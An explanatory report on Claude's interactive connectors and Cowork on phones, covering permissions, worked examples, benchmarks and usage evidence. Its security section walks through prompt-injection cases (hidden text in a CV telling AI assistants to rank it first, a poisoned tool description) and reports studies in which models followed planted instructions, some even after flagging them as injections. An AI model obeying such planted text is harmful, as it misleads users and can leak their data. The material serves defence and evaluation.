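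Someone using a connector on a phone no longer has to decide in advance how big the job is. They can ask for a chart, look at it, and then ask Claude to turn the figures into a report, because the connectors and earlier messages are already available in the conversation.

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface* that Anthropic made the change because many customers struggled to choose the right tab. Vonk accepts that this was a problem but objects that the model now both picks the approach and does the work, with no independent check on its choice. Someone who wants one number might start a long task by accident. Anthropic suggests telling Claude when a quick answer is enough, which is easy but returns some of the choice to the user.

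A wrong choice can also use up more of the subscription's allowance, because each step takes tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure usage. Nolan cites a Stanford study in which agents working on programming tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat reasoning. A report with a few database queries and some slides probably needs far fewer tokens than those programming tasks. Anthropic says only that multi-step tasks use more than quick questions.

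The permission setting now covers the whole conversation. If a user turns on Auto mode so that Claude can finish a report, it stays on for the next request, even if that request is to message a customer. When the merger began, Vonk and Nolan both described asking first as the default, but Anthropic has since made Auto the default on most plans. In July, the company had promised that with Cowork on phones, "nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." Users who want to review actions first can select Manual and keep the relevant tools on "Needs approval".

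Claude Code still has its own interface, and in October Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, a new, separate app for Pro and Max subscribers in which Claude acts as a more proactive agent.

### One weekly report by each route

Suppose a product manager presents five slides every Monday. They show last week's sign-ups, the conversion rate for each traffic source and the change from the week before. The figures come from Amplitude, and the slides follow a design in Canva.

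**In a conversation**, the manager asks Claude for last week's sign-ups by source, and Amplitude's chart appears on the phone. If the dates are wrong, the manager can correct them before the numbers go into a slide. The manager then asks Claude to copy last week's Canva deck and replace the figures, and looks at the new pages. This takes several messages and most of the manager's attention. For a quick check, such as whether sign-ups fell over the weekend, the first chart is enough, and the other routes are probably no faster.

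**Dispatch** is worth using if the report also needs something from the computer, such as advertising costs in a spreadsheet on an office PC. The manager sends the request from the train. Claude reads the spreadsheet on the PC, gets the other figures from Amplitude and edits the slides through Canva's connector. If Claude needs permission to edit the slides and the train is in a tunnel for more than ten minutes, the manager may get the figures without the edited slides.

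A manager who doesn't have Dispatch can start the session in the desktop app before leaving and steer it from the phone. The PC still has to stay on with the app open.

Claude has no reason to use computer use, which means operating the screen itself, if the Amplitude and Canva connectors both work. Without them, it could open Amplitude in a browser, read the numbers from the charts and type them into Canva's editor. That would take many more steps, and an error in any of them could spoil a slide. Computer use would better suit a smaller part of the job, such as copying one revenue figure from a finance program that has no connector.

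To have the job done unattended, the manager can schedule a Cowork task in the cloud for 6 am on Mondays, naming the Amplitude charts and the Canva deck to copy and asking Claude not to share the result. Claude can then do the work with the phone and laptop switched off, provided that everything it needs is available through connectors. The manager would have to move any advertising costs stored on the office PC to a connected service, or have the PC on at 6 am.

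The manager needs to think about permissions beforehand, because in Manual mode Claude may stop at 6 am to ask whether it can edit the deck, and then the slides won't be ready at breakfast. If the company permits it, the manager could set Amplitude's reading tools and Canva's editing tool to "Always allow". Claude edits a copy in this task, so a mistake wouldn't affect last week's deck. But the setting also covers other Canva designs in later conversations, so a manager who edits important designs through Claude may prefer to use Auto mode for this task alone.

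When the slides arrive, the manager can open the session on the phone, ask for the Amplitude chart and compare the two. The first few reports need the most careful checking, because if Claude starts the week on Sunday and the company starts it on Monday, every scheduled report will repeat the error until someone changes the instructions.

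## Security risks of connected tools and embedded interfaces

When Claude prepares a report, it uses documents and messages that the user may never read. Other people wrote them, and other companies run the servers that deliver them. On a phone, one of those companies may also display a web page inside the conversation. The text, the server and the page can each cause harm, and a defence against one may not protect against the others.

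Suppose a recruiter keeps job applications in Box and asks Claude to pick the five strongest. One applicant has added a line of white text, invisible on the page, telling AI assistants to rank this CV first. Claude reads that line with the rest of the document and may follow it, in an attack known as prompt injection.

Whoever runs a server can be careless or malicious. A small firm might set one up so that staff can ask Claude about customers, and forget to require a login. Anyone who finds the address can then look up the same customers. A dishonest developer might offer a free currency converter whose real purpose is to take data from the user's other connected tools.

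An embedded interface can mislead people or leak what they enter. For example, an expenses card might have a button marked "Save draft" that submits the claim, or send an advertising company the names and amounts an employee types.

The MCP Apps standard and Claude's own settings provide five defences:

| Defence | Risk it reduces | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the interface | The page's code reading or changing the Claude app | Planted text that the model reads |
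| Content security policy, which blocks undeclared network addresses | The page sending data to an unknown company | Data going to an address the developer declared |
| Review of the page before display | Malicious code in the page | Harmful text or data that arrives later |
| Loggable messages | Actions that nobody can trace afterwards | The action itself |
| User approval | An action the user doesn't want | A slanted answer, or a request the user misreads |

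### Why a sandbox doesn't stop planted text

A sandbox isolates code, so it can't solve the recruiter's problem, which doesn't involve code. The CV travels as text from Box's server into the model's context without passing through an interface. A connector that returns only text carries the same risk, so prompt injection was already a problem for Claude's phone users before the March 2026 update.

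The recruiter's request and the applicant's hidden line are both text in the model's context. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight, but no technical barrier enforces this the way a phone's operating system stops one app from reading another's files.

An interface can also send text out of its sandbox. The Model Context Protocol lets a page add messages and notes to the conversation, and the page's developer can use these to pass text to the model. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) found that apps sharing a conversation could influence one another, though the study tested ChatGPT, not Claude.

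User approval helps when planted text leads to an action. If the hidden line were an instruction to post the other applicants' details in a shared Slack channel, the recruiter might see an approval prompt and refuse. But ranking the CVs takes no action beyond reading them, so the recruiter has nothing to approve and gets a plausible list with the wrong person at the top.

The prompt shows the action Claude proposes, not the text that led to it. A request to send a message looks the same whether it came from the recruiter's instructions or from a CV. In Auto mode, the recruiter may not see a prompt.

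The recruiter can reduce the damage by switching off Slack and other unneeded connectors before asking Claude to read documents from strangers. Claude would still read the hidden line, but it would have fewer ways to act on it. Opening the top few CVs also helps, because a weak application ranked first suggests that something went wrong.

### How well Claude resists

Planted text still reaches the model, so the risk depends largely on whether the model follows it. Anthropic publishes test results for this, and they improved considerably during 2026.

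VentureBeat reported results that Anthropic published in February for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempted attacks failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rate for a single attempt can therefore understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

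Opus 5 did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against it in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports tests run before the model's release. Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but it was the least likely of the models tested to refuse malicious requests from users. Anthropic ran these agent tests in Claude Code and with the model operating a computer, without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. The results don't cover its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable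 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

None of these figures is specific to connectors in the Claude app. A Slack message and a paragraph on a website both reach the model as text, so resistance to attacks in one probably carries over to the other, but Claude may have different tools available in each case.

The zero for browsers covers 129 scenarios, and attackers can invent new ones, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic has solved the problem. Even a 2% success rate could be enough for someone who plants the same text in thousands of job applications. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved.

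### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

The dishonest currency converter relies on tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection that puts instructions in the material an MCP server supplies. Claude reads every available tool's description, so it may follow an instruction hidden in the converter's description even when the user has asked about something else.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often this works. They ran 45 attack scenarios on every combination of 18 models and 12 set-ups, or 9,720 trials in all. Eleven of the set-ups were frameworks, which are software kits for building AI agents, and the twelfth was OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

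Each trial had a legitimate server with tools for reading files and contacting web addresses, a malicious server with planted instructions, and a folder containing a fake secret. The researchers gave the agent an ordinary task and checked whether it tried to read or send material it shouldn't. They also ran their own web server to record anything sent to it.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the trials that produced a verdict, counting attempts as well as completed thefts. In 255 trials, the secret reached the researchers' server. In another 1,067, the agent called a dummy tool that only recorded the call, so those trials couldn't show whether data would have leaked.

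The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework:

| Model | Trials with a verdict | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 465 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 530 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 527 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 530 | 66 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 530 | 77 | 14.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 493 | 245 | 49.7% |

The figure for Fable 5 excludes trials in which its provider's content filter stopped the request before the model replied. Counting all those refusals as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but would be harsh because the filter prevented the attack.

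In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but followed the instruction anyway. A warning in Claude's reply therefore doesn't prove that Claude ignored the instruction, and the user should check what it did.

None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions for planted instructions. One, smolagents, can run code in an isolated environment, but the poisoned descriptions still reached the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner, which caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed some attacks because the planted text was in a tool's results rather than its description.

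The two researchers sent five reports to four organisations that maintain MCP software, and the organisations rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The maintainers of MCP's own software kit said that protection against a server that changes its tools later should come from the host's review of tool calls, which leaves much of that protection to applications such as Claude.

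The study didn't test the Claude app or connectors from Anthropic's directory. The researchers reached the models through Amazon's cloud service, and each trial included a malicious server and a tool that could send data to any web address. Someone who has connected only Canva and Amplitude gives Claude fewer ways to send data elsewhere. Anthropic's checks should also make a crude attack less likely to reach users through the directory.

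The low rates for newer Claude models are encouraging but may not hold against an attacker who adapts. The scenarios came from published techniques, which may have appeared in the models' training data, and each trial was a single request. A developer could also add a poisoned description after Anthropic's review.

### Servers with weak logins or none

An honest developer can expose data by leaving out a login. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the public internet for remote MCP servers. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines. They sent each candidate an opening MCP message, and 7,973 replied as working MCP servers.

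Of those, 3,233 servers, or 40.55%, let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29% used a fixed password or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, as most Claude connectors do.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the open servers Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. Some services also ran several copies of the same server, so the total is probably higher than the number of separate services.

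The team then examined OAuth servers in detail and confirmed 325 flaws. All 119 servers they could test had at least one. The most common flaw involved the address where a service sends the sign-in code after the user approves access. On 114 of the servers, anyone could register their own address without adequate checks. An employee who followed a deceptive link and approved the request could then give a stranger access to the account.

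On 72 servers, the approval page didn't show where the code would go, so even a careful employee might not notice it going to the wrong place. A stolen code was also easier to use on 81 servers, because they didn't enforce a safeguard that ties the code to the application that requested it.

The 119 servers aren't a fair sample of all OAuth servers, though. The researchers tested only servers that let new AI applications register automatically, and automatic registration is the feature with the most common flaw. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well have been better protected.

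Claude's approval settings do not protect against this kind of theft, because the stranger would connect to the server with other software and the request would never pass through Claude. The user's best defence is to start every connection from Claude's settings and to distrust any message with a link asking for access to a work account.

The researchers found the flawed servers by scanning the internet, so it isn't clear how many, if any, appear in Anthropic's directory. The share with no login has little relevance to Slack or Canva, whose connectors require users to sign in. The OAuth results are more relevant, because a server's tools can pass Anthropic's tests even if the server handles sign-in badly. Custom connectors deserve the most suspicion because Anthropic doesn't review them.

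### What an interface can still do inside its sandbox

MCP Apps must run in the sandbox, which stops the page from reading the conversation around it, the Claude app's stored data, or the cookies that keep a user logged in. A faulty or malicious chart can spoil its own card, but it can't rewrite Claude's reply.

The content security policy controls where the page can connect. The developer lists the outside addresses the page needs, such as one that supplies map images, and the host blocks everything else. If the developer lists none, the page can't contact any outside address.

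For the expenses card, the policy would block the advertising company if the developer hadn't listed its address. This protects users from a careless developer whose page includes someone else's tracking code, or from an attacker who slips code into the page. It gives little protection from a dishonest developer, who can list the advertising company's address.

The policy also covers only the page's own connections. An expenses service has to receive a claim to process it, and its server can then pass the details on where the host can't monitor them. What a user types into the card is therefore about as private as what they type into the service's own app. Claude's tool calls may also include details from earlier in the conversation, so a medical appointment that an employee has just mentioned could end up in the description of a taxi fare.

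Page review works best against malicious code. The host can inspect the page in advance because the server supplies it separately from the data. The Agentic AI Foundation says hosts "can" review pages and "can" require approval when an interface calls a tool, so both measures are optional. Anthropic also uses "can" in its help page and doesn't promise to check every interface page.

A reviewer may also miss the misleading button, because the label "Save draft" and the code that submits the claim are each harmless on their own. To spot the mismatch, the reviewer has to know what the button is supposed to do. If Claude asked for approval after the tap, the employee would have another chance to notice that the button submits the claim.

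Messages between the page and Claude use a format that software can log. If an expenses claim is disputed, a log could show that the button called the tool for submitting claims, and when. Anthropic describes these messages as auditable but doesn't explain on its help page who keeps the logs or how a user can see them. Anthropic makes the connector's developer responsible for what the interface shows, so an employee with a complaint would probably have to start with the expenses service.

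### How many applications ask before acting

Claude users can require approval before a tool runs, but many other MCP applications have no such option. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It excluded very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

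The researchers classified 50 applications by hand and used a language model for the rest. The model agreed with their own labels 98.3% of the time on the first 50, and 96.5% of the time on another 30 that they checked later. They looked for three kinds of control:

| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Keeps a log of MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets users switch servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
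| Waits for the user's approval before running a tool | 37.2% |

In 20.0% of the applications, users could not restrict the tools or approve their use, so the model could run anything the server offered. Most of these applications kept a log, which might help explain an unwanted message but wouldn't have prevented it.

Majeed and colleagues didn't study Claude, whose app isn't open source. The app has both tool switches and approval prompts, so in principle it offers more control than most of the applications in the study. But the researchers recorded whether an application's code included an approval step, not how often people used it or read the prompts. A Claude user who chooses "Always allow" for every tool loses most of that extra control.

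The mix of applications also affects how to interpret the 37.2%. Only 68.7% of the applications were assistants for ordinary users. The rest were mostly developer tools or software that manages other servers, where a prompt before every action may make less sense.

The difference matters to a company whose staff use the same MCP server with several AI applications, because approval settings in Claude don't apply in the others. A company that wants to prevent deletions everywhere has to remove the permission to delete at the service itself.

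### Confirmed exposures

The clearest case in these studies is a server for customer records that Zhou and colleagues found during their scan. Its owner intended it for internal use but hadn't set up a login. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 company records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported it, and the flaw was listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

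The work tool exposed business data, but the study doesn't show that anyone stole the records or that the server was connected to Claude.

Zhou and colleagues obtained nine CVE entries for sign-in flaws. One flaw, in a server that lets AI tools create, edit and delete documents in a shared workspace, could have let an attacker take over a user's account. The entry confirms the weakness but does not show that any data was stolen, because the researchers did not use real people's data.

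In June 2025, Asana told customers that a bug in its MCP server could have exposed one organisation's data to users at others, and it took the server offline while it fixed the bug. The fault was in how Asana's server separated its customers' data, so no prompt injection was involved and an approval prompt in Claude wouldn't have helped.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning against Claude Desktop, using hidden text in tool descriptions to extract data, according to Shaikh and Montaruli. That was almost a year before interactive connectors reached phones, and Anthropic has since released several generations of more resistant models.

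### What changes on a phone

None of the three measurement studies tested a phone app separately. Most of their findings should still apply to phones, because the model and the connected servers do the same work whichever device the user has. For example, a line hidden in a CV is just as effective when the recruiter asks about the CV from a phone.

Phones differ most in their interface. Anthropic's security summary doesn't discuss WebViews separately. On an iPhone, a deceptive page could also capture pictures or sound if the user gave it camera or microphone access.

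A small screen may also make deception easier. In full screen, a connector's page takes up most of the display, so a fake login form would have little around it to show that it is fake. Claude's header and message box stay visible, which helps users who know what they look like. Someone who sees an unexpected password request in a card can close the card and open the service's own app instead.

A new Cowork session started on the phone for a longer task can't open folders on the user's computer, so text planted in a Slack message can't lead Claude to the files there. A session started on the desktop doesn't have that protection.

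## Evidence on accuracy and on work done from phones

Even without an attack, Claude can make mistakes, such as querying the wrong week or stopping after finding half of what the user asked for. Researchers have measured how often models make such mistakes with real MCP servers, though not in Claude's phone app. There is less evidence on whether people want to work this way on a phone.

### How a benchmark scores tool use

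*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, a fixed set of 1,000 tasks for comparing models, that uses 36 real MCP servers. The servers include Slack, the document tool Notion and the online database Airtable, but not Figma, Canva or Amplitude.

Each task is a single request in ordinary language that doesn't name any service or tool. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours on each one. The model gets about 15 tools on average and needs about four of them. The others are distractors that look plausible but don't help. Almost all the tasks need at least two servers, and the model can make up to 100 tool calls.

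To score a task, the experts break the correct answer into separate facts, called claims, with an average of between four and five per task. A second AI model checks the answer against each claim and gives it 1 point, half a point or nothing. The answer passes if its average score across the claims is at least 0.75. Only the final answer counts, so a model can use different steps from the experts' and still pass.

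The result depends a little on which AI model does the grading. When Bandi and colleagues used three different AI judges, the pass rates they gave the same model differed by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

### A task with a three-way tie

In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about controls on online advertising. The user also asks which of their own advertising campaigns that started between 2015 and 2023 had the highest engagement rate. The answer should give the campaign's start date and locality, such as national or international.

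The model has 12 tools and needs three. One searches for research papers, another finds the advertising database in Notion, and the third queries that database. The other nine are distractors, including tools for searching Slack and for reading an unrelated store of notes.

Three campaigns tie at 15%, although the request implies a single winner. The five claims are the paper's title, its abstract, the tie, the three start dates and the three localities.

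Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, has published two models' answers to this task. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the store of notes, which was about a construction company. It told the user it couldn't find the data and scored 0.4, a fail. GPT-5 found all three campaigns, pointed out the tie and scored 1.

An answer that named only one campaign would look complete to the user. It would get two points for the paper, none for the tie and perhaps half a point each for the dates and localities. Its total would be three points out of five, or 0.6, which is a fail. But an answer that got only the localities wrong would score 0.8 and pass, so the pass rate includes some answers with a mistake.

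### Scores in 2026

Scale AI's current table includes these results:

| Model | Company | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 69.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 40.2% |

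The margin of error is about two points for each of the top three, so their order isn't certain. The table has no entry yet for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

Older scores aren't comparable with these because Scale AI changed its method in April 2026. It upgraded the judge, let models retry after temporary errors and replaced the 20-turn limit with the limit of 100 tool calls. These changes probably explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scores 62.3% in an older passage on Scale AI's page and 69.8% in the table.

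The best scores may also overstate the accuracy most people get in the app. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus models handled 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, compared with 54% of Claude Code sessions. Someone who wants Claude to combine data from several services has good reason to first check which model is selected.

Most failures came after the model had used its tools successfully. Bandi and colleagues classified 63.3% of all failures as errors of understanding or reasoning, such as misreading the request, stopping too soon or combining the results wrongly. The other 36.7% were problems with the tool calls.

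The mix of errors has changed between versions of Claude. Opus 4.6 stopped too early on about 8% of all tasks, and Opus 4.7 on less than 1%. But Opus 4.7 combined its results wrongly on about 5% of tasks, up from 2%. Users only partly benefit from this change, because they can often see when half an answer is missing but can't easily tell when a total is wrong.

MCP-Atlas grades only the text of the final answer, so it's a poor guide to whether Claude changed the right slide. *MCPMark* (2025) is a better guide because, according to Bandi and colleagues, it uses scripts to check the outcome in live software, though it has only 127 tasks on five servers.

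Commercial design and analytics tools are hard to include in such tests because they need accounts or access keys. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) started with 5,588 server configurations, removed those that needed a key and eventually kept 70 servers. These benchmarks therefore don't measure how reliably Claude edits a poster in Canva or how often it picks the right event in Amplitude.

### How small errors add up

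A model that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail often on a long task. Suppose the product manager's Monday report takes ten steps, in which Claude gets this week's figures and last week's, finds the old slide deck, copies it, reads it and edits five slides. If Claude has a 98% chance of getting each step right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. Over a year of weekly reports, about nine or ten would contain a mistake.

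| Reliability of each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If Claude misunderstands what the company means by a sign-up, several steps will be wrong in the same report. The same number of errors spoils fewer reports when they cluster like this than when they are spread evenly. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, the share of correct reports could range from 80%, if no report has more than one error, to 98%, if every bad report is wrong at all ten steps. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case. Claude can also notice that a call has failed and try again, so a mistake doesn't always spoil the result.

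Running the same calculation in reverse gives an estimate of reliability per step from a model's pass rate on MCP-Atlas. The experts' solutions in that benchmark take an average of 9.8 tool calls. At that length, Fable 5.1's pass rate corresponds to about 98.6% reliability per step, and Haiku 4.5's to about 91%. That difference of less than eight points is enough for Fable 5.1 to pass most tasks while Haiku 4.5 fails most of them. These figures are rough because tasks vary in length and an answer can pass with a mistake in it. Scale AI's website also gives a shorter typical length of three to six calls, which would put Fable 5.1 between 96% and 98% per step.

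### Whether seeing the chart helps

The calculation doesn't account for the user, who may catch a mistake before it reaches a slide. If the manager caught and corrected half of Claude's errors at each step, the effective reliability would rise from 98% to 99%, and about five reports a year would contain a mistake instead of nine or ten.

An interactive connector should make some errors easier to catch. A chart from Amplitude shows the dates and grouping that Claude chose, which a sentence such as "Sign-ups rose 4%" can leave out. The chart also comes straight from Amplitude, so the user can check Claude's summary against it. This could expose cases where the model has the right data but reports it wrongly, an error that became more common in Opus 4.7. Layout errors in a poster are even easier to catch, because anyone looking at the picture can see if the date has run off the edge.

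Other errors would remain, such as a chart of the wrong event, and a small card may leave out the figure that matters. A polished chart could even make people less careful.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the interface helps. MCP-Atlas involves no people and no interface, and each task is a single request, so there is no chance for a user to correct a misunderstanding, such as data from the wrong week. A proper test would show two groups the same results on a phone, one as text and the other as interactive charts, with errors planted in both. Researchers could then count how many errors each group found and measure how long the checking took.

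### What people ask assistants on phones

The best comparison of phones and computers comes from Microsoft, and it suggests that people used Copilot, its AI assistant, on their phones mainly for things other than work. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations, a random sample of about 144,000 a day from January to September 2025. Software removed identifying details and labelled each conversation with a topic, such as "Work and Career", and a purpose, such as searching or getting advice.

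Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour of the day and in every month, while work was the most common topic on computers between 8 am and 5 pm. Work was also involved in several of the ten most common pairings of topic and purpose on computers, but in none of the ten most common on phones.

Work was still among the ten most common phone topics in June. The study ranks topics but doesn't give their shares, so work could account for many conversations even with a low rank.

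Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded anyone signed in with a company or school account. This is a bigger limitation for judging Claude's connectors, because many people who use Amplitude or Asana at work would have such an account. A second Microsoft study, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined about 5.5 million sessions with the workplace version of Copilot and estimated that 82% to 89% of its use was for work, but its main findings compare industries and occupations, not devices.

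Microsoft has followed up its consumer study only on health, in *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah), which looked at more than half a million health conversations from January 2026. Outside researchers can't easily study other topics on phones, because they can record what volunteers do in a browser but often not what they do in a phone app. *The New Shape of Search* (2026), which measured the use of several assistants, missed conversations in phone apps for this reason.

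Costa-Gomes and colleagues concluded that an assistant on a computer should focus on dense information and getting work done, while one on a phone might favour empathy, brevity and personal guidance. Three months later, Anthropic added dashboards and project boards to the Claude mobile app. The Copilot data don't show that this was a mistake, because they describe what people did before the feature existed, and people won't ask for a project board they can't open in a phone conversation.

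### When people use Claude, and what for

Anthropic's June report shows when people use Claude but doesn't separate phones from computers. Personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Business correspondence peaked slightly from 10 to 11 am, and recipe requests peaked at 6 pm.

Much work therefore continues at weekends. The work people bring to Claude at night and at weekends also leans towards better-paid occupations, such as marketing management and programming. People in these jobs might well want to check a dashboard away from their desks, but the report doesn't show whether they were using a phone or a laptop.

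Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) gives more detail about the longer tasks that people hand over. It covers 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May, drawn from more than 600,000 organisations. An automated system sorted the sessions into 20 categories, of which these were the largest:

| Type of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
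| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running software and servers | 7.0% |
| Research | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |

The first category includes pulling scattered updates into one report and reconciling spreadsheets. It is large partly because marketing, finance and human resources had no separate categories. Anthropic also capped the number of sessions it collected each hour, so the figures show the mix of work but not its volume, and they underweight busy hours.

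These sessions suggest demand for the kind of work connectors support, since a report built from scattered updates usually needs data from several services. They don't measure interactive connectors, and they provide little evidence about phone use, because the sample ended more than five weeks before Cowork reached the phone app. Anthropic doesn't give a separate count of tasks sent from phones through Dispatch.

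### No usage figures for the March feature

Anthropic hasn't published how many people use interactive connectors on phones, how often they return to them or how much time they save. In its survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 86% reported that AI had made their work faster. But the survey left out people with fewer than five recent sessions, relied on respondents' own estimates and didn't ask specifically about interactive connectors.

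Opus 4.7 took an average of 71 seconds to complete an MCP-Atlas task. That may be quick for a question that draws on Notion and two other services, but someone who wants one number from a familiar dashboard could probably find it sooner in the service's own app. Bandi and colleagues didn't time people doing the same tasks, so their results don't show whether using the model saves time.

Figures for other Claude features don't help much either. The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* draws on Microsoft's internal data about people using Claude inside Office apps. The data come from a competitor and concern a different product.

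The remaining evidence is the reaction at launch, including the votes on Product Hunt. People can vote for a product, or like its demonstration video, without having installed it. The voters also follow new software for fun or for a living, and may have little in common with a sales manager who has to look up last month's figures while on a train. A vote on 26 March is not evidence that the voter was still using the feature in April, and a product's place in the daily ranking depends on what else came out that day.
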